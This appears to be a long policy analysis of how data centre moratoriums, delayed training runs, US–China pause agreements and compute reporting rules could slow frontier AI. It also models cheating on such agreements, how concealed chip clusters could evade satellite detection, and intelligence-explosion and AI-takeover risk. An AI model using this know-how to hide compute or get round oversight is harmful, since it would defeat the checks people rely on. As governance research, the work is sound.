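Relocation would shorten all of these delays. In the Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums — and Slower Growth*, the economist Allison Schrager argues that a state's control over the technology is "largely an illusion" because another state will build what it refuses. Masley has the impression that large AI companies mostly don't fight local opposition or spend much on countering it, which suggests they are not very worried. On this view, slowing AI much would take a national moratorium and strong export controls.

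Moving a project takes time, though, and the new site may face the same shortages. The Week's *Data centers: A physical drag on the AI boom* lists shortages of workers and gas turbines, limited grid capacity and slow permits among the industry's problems. When regulators in New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for a campus called Project Jupiter, Oracle issued a legal notice to protect itself financially if the project was late or cancelled. A developer that has to find a new source of power could lose much more time than one that only needs new land.

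These shortages also make it harder to estimate how much delay a ban would add. Goldman Sachs estimates that only half of planned data-centre capacity may materialise in the near term. A moratorium would therefore block some projects that would have failed anyway. If the turbines and chips meant for a blocked site went to another site that was waiting for them, frontier developers could have almost as much compute as they would without a moratorium.

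A national halt would leave fewer alternatives. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* suggests that even a year's freeze on construction might delay frontier AI by only "a matter of months". Existing data centres would keep running, and investors could pay for better research or prepare power supplies for when building resumed. That estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, but it is reasonable to expect a delay shorter than the twelve months in the table. Developers could also install newer chips in old buildings if a ban covered only new construction. Heffernan notes that the Sanders bill would cover upgrades as well.

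The timing also depends on which stage of construction a law stops. A ban on new permits would have little effect at first, because chips arriving in the year of the ban would go into buildings already under construction. Stopping work at unfinished sites would affect the supply of computing power much sooner.

### A six-week delay in training

A developer can also slow down without giving up any chips. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

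The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used its own model to estimate the effect of starting a training run six weeks later. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, and suspects this is slightly too low. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks because research continues in the meantime, so the later run can use better methods, and the chips reserved for it can do other work until it starts.

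Lifland's estimates are much larger for waiting periods, which would require a developer to wait before using each new model for AI research. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

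These figures are all midpoints of wide ranges. They also come from a model in which AI speeds up its own development, so restricting AI research has a large effect. If that feedback is weaker than the AI Futures Project expects, waiting periods would cause less delay. Still, the comparison shows why progress can continue during six weeks without a training run. It also shows that rules on how developers use their chips could cause more delay than some limits on construction.

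### A sudden loss of compute

The most extreme case is a country that suddenly loses most of its chips, for example in a war. In simulations, this caused a delay of roughly one to five years, depending on the scale of the loss and whether new chips kept arriving. If the loss came in the last year before superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), the delay was no more than three years in any scenario.

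Losing even 90 per cent of installed chips makes little difference if the supply of new ones continues as planned. The proportional rule gives a similar result. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, such a loss would at first put a developer almost two years behind, but the next year's planned deliveries would exceed the entire original stock and cut the gap to about three months. After another year, the gap would be less than one month. Future chips therefore matter more than those already running, which supports the idea that a long halt to construction could have a substantial effect.

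In the simulations, a government could also offset much of the loss by giving most of the surviving compute to the leading developer and stopping it from serving customers, so that the remaining chips could be used for far more research. Companies under a civilian moratorium could do this to a lesser extent by rationing customers' access.

### Rivals who continue

Delaying one developer may delay the arrival of dangerous capability by less, since another developer may get there first. Anthropic's competitors made no matching promise to postpone their own training runs by six weeks, and a ban in the United States would not bind developers in China. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably need an international agreement.

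At their current pace, Chinese models would reach today's American frontier in about six and a half months. They would take somewhat longer if an American halt left their developers with less to learn from. Once they caught up, continuing the halt would hold back only American models.

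## Models of races and pauses: the effect of a growing stock of chips

Most proposals for a long slowdown rely on an agreement between the United States and China, because neither wants to stop while the other continues. Such an agreement would have to overcome the pressures that make companies and governments build data centres, and deal with the chips that keep accumulating while research is paused.

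### How construction becomes a competitive move

Construction can escalate when competitors add capacity because they fear falling behind, and then feel pressure to keep it in use because it was expensive.

The value that companies place on speed is evidence for the first step. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie think tank, modelled the finances of a 100 MW data centre in ten countries. In the United States, opening a year late costs the owner about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of the site's lifetime value, which is more than a doubling of electricity prices would cost. Part of the loss is delayed revenue, but a developer that gets its chips sooner can also train better models sooner, then use them to win customers and to build the next generation. A data centre's value to a developer therefore depends partly on how fast its competitors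 are building.

Governments also compete. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that China has put more than $150 billion into the AI industry since 2014 and added a support package of up to $47.5 billion in 2024. The European Commission announced a programme for large computing clusters, but construction had not begun more than a year later. Chinese companies still spend far less than American ones. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

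None of this proves that one company's construction caused another's, since strong demand would also lead every developer to build quickly. Developers hold back more than a pure race would suggest. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that uncertainty about returns keeps investors from investing everything they have in more compute.

The evidence for the second step is better. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 per cent of a data centre's capital cost, and owners replace them every three to six years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that this equipment loses about seven times as much value each year as the owner spends on electricity, so switching the chips off saves little. A fully used 100 MW site can earn nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, the owner of an idle gigawatt campus would give up almost $2 billion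 a month while interest on borrowed money accumulated.

These costs push owners to use their chips, but not necessarily for dangerous research, since customers' fees can also repay a loan. A pause limited to frontier training would therefore cost owners much less than a shutdown, provided the chips suited other work, which isn't guaranteed. Gan points to a warning in Anthropic's filing that a change in the company's needs could leave it with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits it poorly.

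### Whether restraint can be in a country's interest

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, doubts that the incentives must be this bad. In Carlsmith's example, a country faces a 50 per cent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60 per cent chance if its rival does, and a 10 per cent chance if neither rushes.

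A country that expects its rival to rush has reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which either restraint or racing can be stable, depending on what each side expects of the other. A huge building programme could therefore do harm simply by convincing the other side that restraint is hopeless.

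The argument fails if one government thinks the danger is imaginary. Carlsmith acknowledges that such a government might rush whatever its rival did, and might not want an agreement.

### Gan's agreement model

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) makes the less hopeful assumption that each country would gain by cheating if nobody was watching. In its model, a leading country and a follower agree to stop capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. The model shows how long each would have to react if the other secretly resumed, and how that time changes as both acquire more chips.

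The follower starts six months behind. Its speed is the sum of two parts:

follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

The second part is diffusion, meaning what the follower learns from the leader through channels such as published methods. It closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, δ (delta), which Gan sets at 10.6 per cent. At first diffusion provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks and there is less left to learn, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by its own research. If its own research speed, a, were constant and the initial gap were G, catching up would take

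T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

When diffusion is about four times as fast as the follower's own research, this formula gives a catch-up time of about 12 months for a six-month lead. Gan's full model, in which research accelerates, also starts at 12 months.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, with or without an agreement. The research elasticity is one half, so research speed rises with the square root of compute. After 24 months of a pause that both sides respect, the capability gap is unchanged, but the follower has 16 times as many chips and could do its own research four times as fast. If it started cheating then, it would draw level in 5.74 months. This is longer than the three months that the fourfold speedup alone would suggest, because extra chips do not speed up diffusion.

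The leader therefore has less and less time to discover a violation and respond. Gan gives each outcome a value to the countries: 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for cheating without an answer from the other side, and 1.0 for an open race. A cheat who is caught in time ends up in the open race. To make cheating unattractive, the chance of catching it in time must be at least

(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 32 per cent

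Inspectors need to work more intensively to reach 32 per cent in six months than in twelve. With Gan's figures, the cost of monitoring to each country is about 10.3 divided by the catch-up time in months. Neither country will accept a cost above 1.5, which is what it gains from restraint compared with an open race. The costs in the table are calculated from the payoffs Gan reports.

| Months since the pause began | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring cost to each country | Worth paying? |
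|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | yes |
| 18.9 | 6.89 months | 1.50 | only just |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | no |

At month 18.9, monitoring cancels out the gain from cooperation. After that, both countries would rather race than cooperate with monitoring, even though neither has cheated and the follower is no closer than before.

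All of these inputs are illustrative. Gan took the timings from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and says there is no evidence on which to base the values placed on survival and control. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last through month 31.8. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would end at month 10.9. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could begin at the baseline cost of monitoring.

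Two features of the model call for caution. First, it treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive, although in the simulation a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still finish first, at month 39.6. Second, its values assume a smaller danger than the simulation, in which a full-speed race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. With a danger that large, the leader would at first rather let a cheat win than join the race, so its threat to resume research would not deter cheating. The agreement would work only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

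The date of 18.9 months should therefore carry almost no weight, but the direction of the effect is more reliable. In every variant Gan tests that leaves any time to respond, that time shrinks as compute grows.

Under the same equations, if the agreement froze the number of chips, a follower that cheated in month 24 would face the original gap with the original chips, so catching up would take at least 12 months and monitoring would not become more expensive. This is a good reason to include data centres in an agreement to pause research. In the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, progress slows in proportion to compute growth, so a freeze would also produce part of the slowdown that the pause is meant to achieve.

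### Plan A and the "dry tinder" objection

The best-known plan for a joint slowdown, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, lets the stock of chips grow enormously. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project calls the scenario Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move almost all of them to data centres that both can audit. They set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause development when AI systems are about as able as the best human experts, and use vast numbers of these systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

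The plan depends on chips for this research and for the economic growth that is supposed to maintain support from voters and governments. It is also meant to finish within a decade or two, because agreements between rivals tend to break down. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which was disrupted in 2023 by Russia's war in Ukraine and expired in 2026.

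Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the chips built under Plan A to flammable buildings that a city puts up while holding back a fire. The plan restricts software progress from about 2030, but compute still grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal behind the plan then collapsed, those chips could power an intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI research. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes such an explosion about five times as fast.

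The effect is smaller under Gan's square-root assumption, where ten times the compute makes research about 3.2 times as fast. The table applies both assumptions to an explosion that would have taken a year with the chips of 2030.

| Chips compared with 2030 | Five times as fast for each tenfold increase | Gan's square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times (2033) | about two weeks | about five weeks |
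| 10,000 times (2040) | about 14 hours | less than four days |

Unused software makes the problem worse. Under Plan A, developers publish new algorithms, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned algorithms at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to start their own intelligence explosion.

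Plan A's main protection is a threat called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep running. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) earlier proposed a related form of deterrence, in which rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate through AI.

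Forethought doubts that a government could detect a violation and destroy the other side's data centres within days, and doubts even more that it would choose to. Nuclear deterrence works because each side refrains from attacking to avoid retaliation. Here, the injured country would have to attack knowing that it would lose its own data centres in return. To prevent rapid rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the other side's automated industry, and accept the same losses itself. The response in Gan's model is far more plausible because the injured country only has to restart its research.

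Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, replies that the plan addresses the overhang in a supplement and through mutually assured compute destruction. Forethought finds the second answer fragile. A reader commenting on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects to the speeds instead. Some research steps take a fixed time, so if an experiment needs a week, more chips will not produce its result on the first day. This makes the 14-hour figure very hard to believe, but it does much less to answer the underlying worry, because an explosion that took two months instead of twelve would still leave governments little time to react.

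The importance of the objection depends on what would happen without Plan A. Forethought reasons that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it faster does little further harm. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion, the plan could create the danger it is meant to avoid.

Forethought leans towards the reverse arrangement, which would ban new data centres and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better software. Governments could add chips later if they needed them, whereas few would agree to destroy a valuable stock. But developers with fewer chips might have to rely on smaller models that reason in a form people cannot read, while larger models could reason in ordinary text. Software ideas also leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Forethought is unsure which arrangement is safer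 overall and remains sympathetic to Plan A.

### Overhangs from bans and from pauses

A ban on construction can produce a compute overhang too, if chip factories keep working. Suppose compute would normally double every six months, and a one-year ban stops the construction of data centres but not the production of chips. By the end of the year, the chips in storage have three times the computing capacity of those in data centres.

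Those chips could not all be used as soon as the ban ended, because they would need buildings, electricity and cooling. They would also lose value in storage, so manufacturers would have good reason to cut production once buyers had nowhere to install them. A large overhang is more likely if the ban is short and its end date is widely known, or if other countries take the chips, where they would already be running and developers could rent them during the ban.

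Continuing to build data centres during a research pause increases the danger of a sudden jump in AI capabilities if research resumes. The new chips are already connected and powered, so their owner can switch them from serving customers to research almost immediately. The jump would be larger if researchers had also kept finding better algorithms that they were not allowed to use.

A restriction still gains time even if it creates an overhang. A dangerous system that arrives in 2036 after a sudden jump arrives later than one built in 2030. But capability rises faster at the end, and people have no chance to get used to the stages in between. Carlsmith lists this among the ways that restraint could backfire. Governments could reduce the danger by lifting a ban in steps, limiting how many chips each developer could connect at a time.

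The number of chips also affects whether governments could agree on a pause. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how they could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt. The paper starts from a proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues for an agreement led by the United States and China. Countries would ban training runs above a certain size, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that lets smaller runs achieve the same results.

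Barnett finds that some losses would be much harder to reverse than others. A government could repair a monitoring system that someone had tampered with, or regain influence over AI companies, but recovering chips that had spread to hidden sites would be difficult. Undoing algorithmic progress would be almost impossible. Published estimates of how much the compute needed for a given capability falls each year range from threefold to sixtyfold, and a dangerous training run might eventually fit on hardware too small to monitor. Withdrawing a dangerous model would also be almost impossible, because training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips but running a copy takes only a few.

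On this analysis, giant data centres are less of an obstacle to a future agreement than small, scattered ones. Barnett notes that large sites hold the vast majority of AI computing power, which makes it easier to track. But the number of missing chips matters as well as the share. The AI Futures Project thinks governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If they had tried at the end of 2025, when the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5 per cent would have been 300,000, almost four times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. If the share stays the same, every doubling of the stock before an agreement doubles the number that could stay hidden. Chips made afterwards would be less of a problem, because inspectors could follow them from the factory.

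### The argument that democracies should stay ahead

Supporters of rapid construction reply that somebody will build powerful AI, and that it matters greatly who does. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that authoritarian governments could use it to strengthen domestic surveillance and gain military dominance. They also expect such governments to have more accidents, because officials who fear punishment hide bad news, as Soviet officials did before the Chernobyl disaster.

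A lead might also make democracies more careful, because they could spend longer on testing without losing first place. Gan's model supports this part of the argument. A leader whose rival is six months behind and mostly copying can pause for 12 months before the rival catches up. In the simulation, spending that pause on safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent. This assumes the danger ends when the first country finishes development. If the other country's programme also stays dangerous until it finishes, the chance is 94 per cent even with the pause.

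An agreement could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, and that joint rules on AI would mostly restrain the United States. Forethought is more sympathetic to an agreement, but fears that Plan A would let China nearly catch up in chips and give it access to every new algorithm, so that China would be much stronger if the deal failed. Forethought still expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than the plan raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

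These are serious objections to a halt in one country, but they are less convincing as a case for building as fast as possible. A record of breaking trade rules is a reason to insist on inspection, and Gan already models both sides as cheating if they can profit from it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues themselves want democracies to gain ground on their rivals, but say the world does not need a faster build-out overall.

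More chips for the leader also do not directly lengthen its safety margin. In Gan's model, catch-up time depends on the size of the capability gap, the follower's own research and how much the follower can copy. The leader's chips help only if it uses them to widen the gap, which means developing more dangerous systems sooner. Obstructing the follower lengthens catch-up time without that side effect. Cutting the speed of the follower's research by a quarter raises it from 12 months to 13.5, and halving how much the follower can copy raises it to 14.9. Better security at American laboratories might therefore protect the lead as effectively as building more data centres.

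A halt in the United States would not necessarily send new sites to authoritarian countries. *The Compute Coalition* ranks the United States second among its ten countries as a place to build, after the United Arab Emirates. With a one-year delay it falls to fifth, but the three countries that overtake it, Finland, Canada and India, are all democracies. The ranking covers 100 MW sites, which are too small for frontier training, so it is only a rough guide to where the largest campuses would go.

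### Chips for safety research

Safety researchers also need chips. They have to run advanced models to study how those models fail, and Plan A would set billions of AI systems to work on safety. A shortage of compute could slow this research along with other AI work.

Gan recalls that in 2023 OpenAI pledged to spend 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then on controlling superintelligent AI, over four years. The pledge covered only compute already secured, so it would shrink as a share of the total as the company bought more. Other researchers have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

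In the work on allocating compute, Gan asks who should give up chips if a developer does more safety research. At the start of the scenario, the developer allocates half of its compute to capability research, 45 per cent to customers and 5 per cent to safety. A regulator then moves some compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, so that the resulting knowledge protects every later model. Customers lose the equivalent of about 2.1 months of normal service, and capability advances on the same dates as before. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the danger is smaller to begin with.

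These figures again come from an illustrative scenario, and they depend on safety research being very productive. In Gan's agreement model, for instance, a year of ordinary safety work removes almost two-thirds of the danger from every later system, and nobody has shown that real safety research is nearly that effective.

Developers could instead take the compute from capability research. Gan calculates that taking it from customers is cheaper only if, once development is complete, customers could use enough of the freed chips to raise their share of compute from 45 per cent to above 63.5 per cent. Which source is cheaper also depends on how a developer divides its compute now. Anthropic spends most of its compute budget on uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan finds that capability research would be its cheaper source. Taking chips from capability research would also slow the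 arrival of more dangerous models.

Neither option requires a new data centre. In both of Gan's models, safety research advances according to its share of compute and gains nothing from a larger total. This is too strong for real research, since more chips must allow some additional experiments. But a developer that doubled its data centres and kept the same split would double the compute for both safety and capability research. It could give its safety researchers as many extra chips from its existing data centres by raising their share from 5 to 10 per cent.

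## Measurement and reporting: who knows where the chips are

A moratorium, a treaty or a rule about how developers divide their compute can work only if someone knows how many chips exist and who has them. The chips in data centres can be counted in a way that the good ideas of research staff cannot, even though both are inputs to the same research.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI. Large-scale use is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Compute is excludable, meaning whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them. It is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. It also comes from a supply chain that a few companies dominate. The table shows how they rate each input.

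| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | high | high | high | high |
| Data | low | medium | medium | low |
| Algorithms | low | low | medium | medium |
| Staff | medium | medium | low | medium |

The ratings are judgements, but they reflect clear differences. A developer could double its research staff without any change visible from outside, whereas doubling its chips would probably require new buildings and power lines.

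A cloud company can cut off a customer's access to its chips, but nobody can withdraw an algorithm that others have already read. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed. Any number of developers can also use the same algorithm at once, whereas a chip running one developer's work is unavailable to others. Governments have some influence over people through visas and research funding, though privacy and freedom of thought rightly limit it.

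Counting works for chips because two chips of the same model are interchangeable. Researchers differ in ability, and the available measures of it, such as citation counts, favour older people and vary between fields.

Several stages of the chip supply chain depend almost entirely on one or a few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. By contrast, universities in dozens of countries train AI researchers.

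Staff can refuse to do the work, which is a safeguard that hardware cannot provide. Google gave up a US military contract called Project Maven after its employees protested.

This explains why governments that want to slow AI look to data centres first, but it doesn't show that data centres add more to the risk than researchers do. It also means governments could neglect a danger simply because it is hard to count. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues summarise the same research in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* and warn that several of the research's 19 authors worked at OpenAI. The direction of any bias is unclear, since rules for the largest clusters would apply to OpenAI itself.

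### From cooling fans to a number of chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in a satellite image: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. After a press report placed Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of Madison County, found a large area of cleared land, and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

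Local permits supply details that images cannot. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, so the application gives the number and size of the generators and sometimes includes blueprints. Researchers then estimate the number of chips in two steps:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × 1.74)

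The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The factor of 1.74 covers the rest of the server and the networking equipment.

OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, is a good example because many sources describe it. Epoch AI compared six estimates of the total power of one of the site's eight buildings, some based on company reports and others on the cooling equipment or the chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Dividing that by 1.4, the usual allowance for cooling and other overheads at such sites, gives 105 MW of IT power. This is close to the 103 MW that the company Crusoe had reported, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

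The first building uses Nvidia's B200 chips, which draw about 1,200 watts each. The second step is therefore

103,000,000 / (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 49,000 chips

This is close to the 50,000 that Epoch AI expected the building to hold. Each chip has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, so the building has roughly 127,000 H100-equivalents and the whole site has about a million.

If this estimate were off by the typical factor of 1.4, one building could have from 74 to 144 MW of IT power, or about 91,000 to 178,000 H100-equivalents. The uncertainty at Abilene is smaller because Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW between them, or exactly 103 MW each. Few sites have confirmation this clear, and it still comes from a company with a stake in the project.

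Opening dates are less certain than estimates of power capacity. The third and fourth buildings at Abilene looked complete from above on 24 March 2026, but a month later Oracle said only 200 MW was running, the capacity of the first two. Epoch AI inferred the November opening date of the last two buildings, which account for a quarter of the site's listed capacity, from the pace of earlier construction.

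The method works best when the cooling equipment is visible and familiar. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But Epoch AI at first put Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at an unrealistic 1.5 GW because its researchers mistook one type of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious fans outside. In tests against other evidence, the cooling model's estimates ranged from 77 to 118 per cent of the reference values, but its designers adjusted it partly to fit those values, so it may do worse at new sites.

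Other groups count data centres from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells its estimates privately and that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to read the images.

### How much of the world's compute these counts cover

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its directory of data centres covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had put coverage at 44 per cent in September, when the directory had 86 sites. The directory still consists mostly of American sites, and it leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024 and many below about 100 MW.

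The interval is wide partly because the world total is an estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* derives this total from chipmakers' revenue, prices and statements to investors. Most of its figures could be about 1.5 times too high or too low. They are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon's own chips. The total also includes chips that have been delivered but are not yet running, and the delay between delivery and use can last for months.

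Sales records identify owners much better than satellite images do. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that outsiders can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to a named company. The remaining 4.5 million include 1.1 million that belong to Chinese companies as a group. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could identify many of the other owners but would still leave about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for, roughly the compute of the whole Abilene site.

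Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in it. Epoch AI's separate estimates for users suggest that five frontier developers were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 30 per cent of the world total. These estimates are rougher, and Google DeepMind's share could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between its laboratory, its products and its cloud customers. Public information is weakest on who uses the chips, which matters more to the argument about catastrophic risk than who owns them.

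All of these methods assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, found that smaller facilities are harder to detect, mainly because their cooling equipment is less conspicuous. In one test, software that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but missed all four smaller ones. A 10 MW facility needs cooling towers or large chiller plants that look out of place on a small building. At 1 MW it can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, and at 0.1 MW it fits inside a 12-metre container. If the owner actively concealed a site, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden cluster of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider this range very uncertain. Intelligence agencies with informants and access to sales records could presumably find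 more.

### Reporting duties and their repeal

Governments can demand the figures that outsiders have to estimate. President Biden did so in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. DatacenterDynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* quotes its reporting thresholds for models, which were more than 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. The order also covered any cluster that was in a single data centre, had fast internal links and could perform 10^20 operations per second. About 50,000 H100s can do this at 8-bit precision, so one building at Abilene would have reached two and a half times the threshold.

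Anyone who acquired or possessed such a cluster had to report its location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2024). Developers had to describe their training plans, security and safety test results. BIS sent developers a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, less than three months after the order. In September it proposed quarterly reports, which would also have covered plans for the next six months. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) shows that BIS had by then raised the minimum link speed for a reportable cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

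BIS never completed the rule. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The threshold in the European Union's AI Act is still in force. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

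California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

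At the federal level, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 uses a test of cyber capabilities instead of a compute threshold. It asks developers, on a voluntary basis, to let the government examine covered models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological models; clusters of 10^20 operations per second | Report models and clusters to the government | Rescinded |
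| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Assess risks and report incidents | In force |
| California's frontier AI act | 10^26 operations | Publish safety plans and report incidents | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Starts in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | None | Voluntary review before release | In force |

Of the rules in the table, only the 2023 order required data centre owners to report their chips, and it is no longer in force. The US government has since required licences for some foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers, but it has not created a general register of clusters in the United States. ChinaTalk argues that even the controls on China need cloud companies to check their customers, because otherwise the government cannot know how Chinese developers use the compute they rent.

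### What regulators have learned

The American experience suggests that a reporting duty is workable. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, agrees but notes that nobody has tested how accurate or complete the reports would be if companies had reason to mislead. European and British regulators also depend on developers' own figures. BIS promised to keep the information confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how well its survey worked.

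A register based on an executive order is easy to end. The next president revoked this order on his first day in office, whereas repealing the European or state laws would take a legislative vote.

Thresholds also become outdated quickly. Ansari reports a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. The AI Act allows the Commission to change the threshold but includes no formula for doing so. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would need to reach each threshold if their chips ran at 40 per cent of their rated 8-bit speed.

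| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small for satellites to find reliably | 1,000 | 5 months | 4 years |
| About the smallest that satellites find reliably | 10,000 | 15 days | 5 months |
| The 2023 US reporting threshold | 50,000 | 3 days | 1 month |
| One building at Abilene | 127,000 | 28 hours | 12 days |
| All of Abilene | 1,019,000 | 3.4 hours | 34 hours |

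The two American thresholds of 2023 matched well, since a cluster just large enough to report would have taken about a month to train a model just large enough to report. Today's largest sites can pass either model threshold within two days. The smaller clusters in the table matter more for a treaty. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could finish in about two weeks. Enforcing such a low limit would require finding facilities that satellites can easily miss.

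American officials have become more interested in what a model can do than in how much compute went into it. The Congressional Research Service describes the voluntary tests and reports that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. It warns that a voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

### Whether training compute still indicates danger

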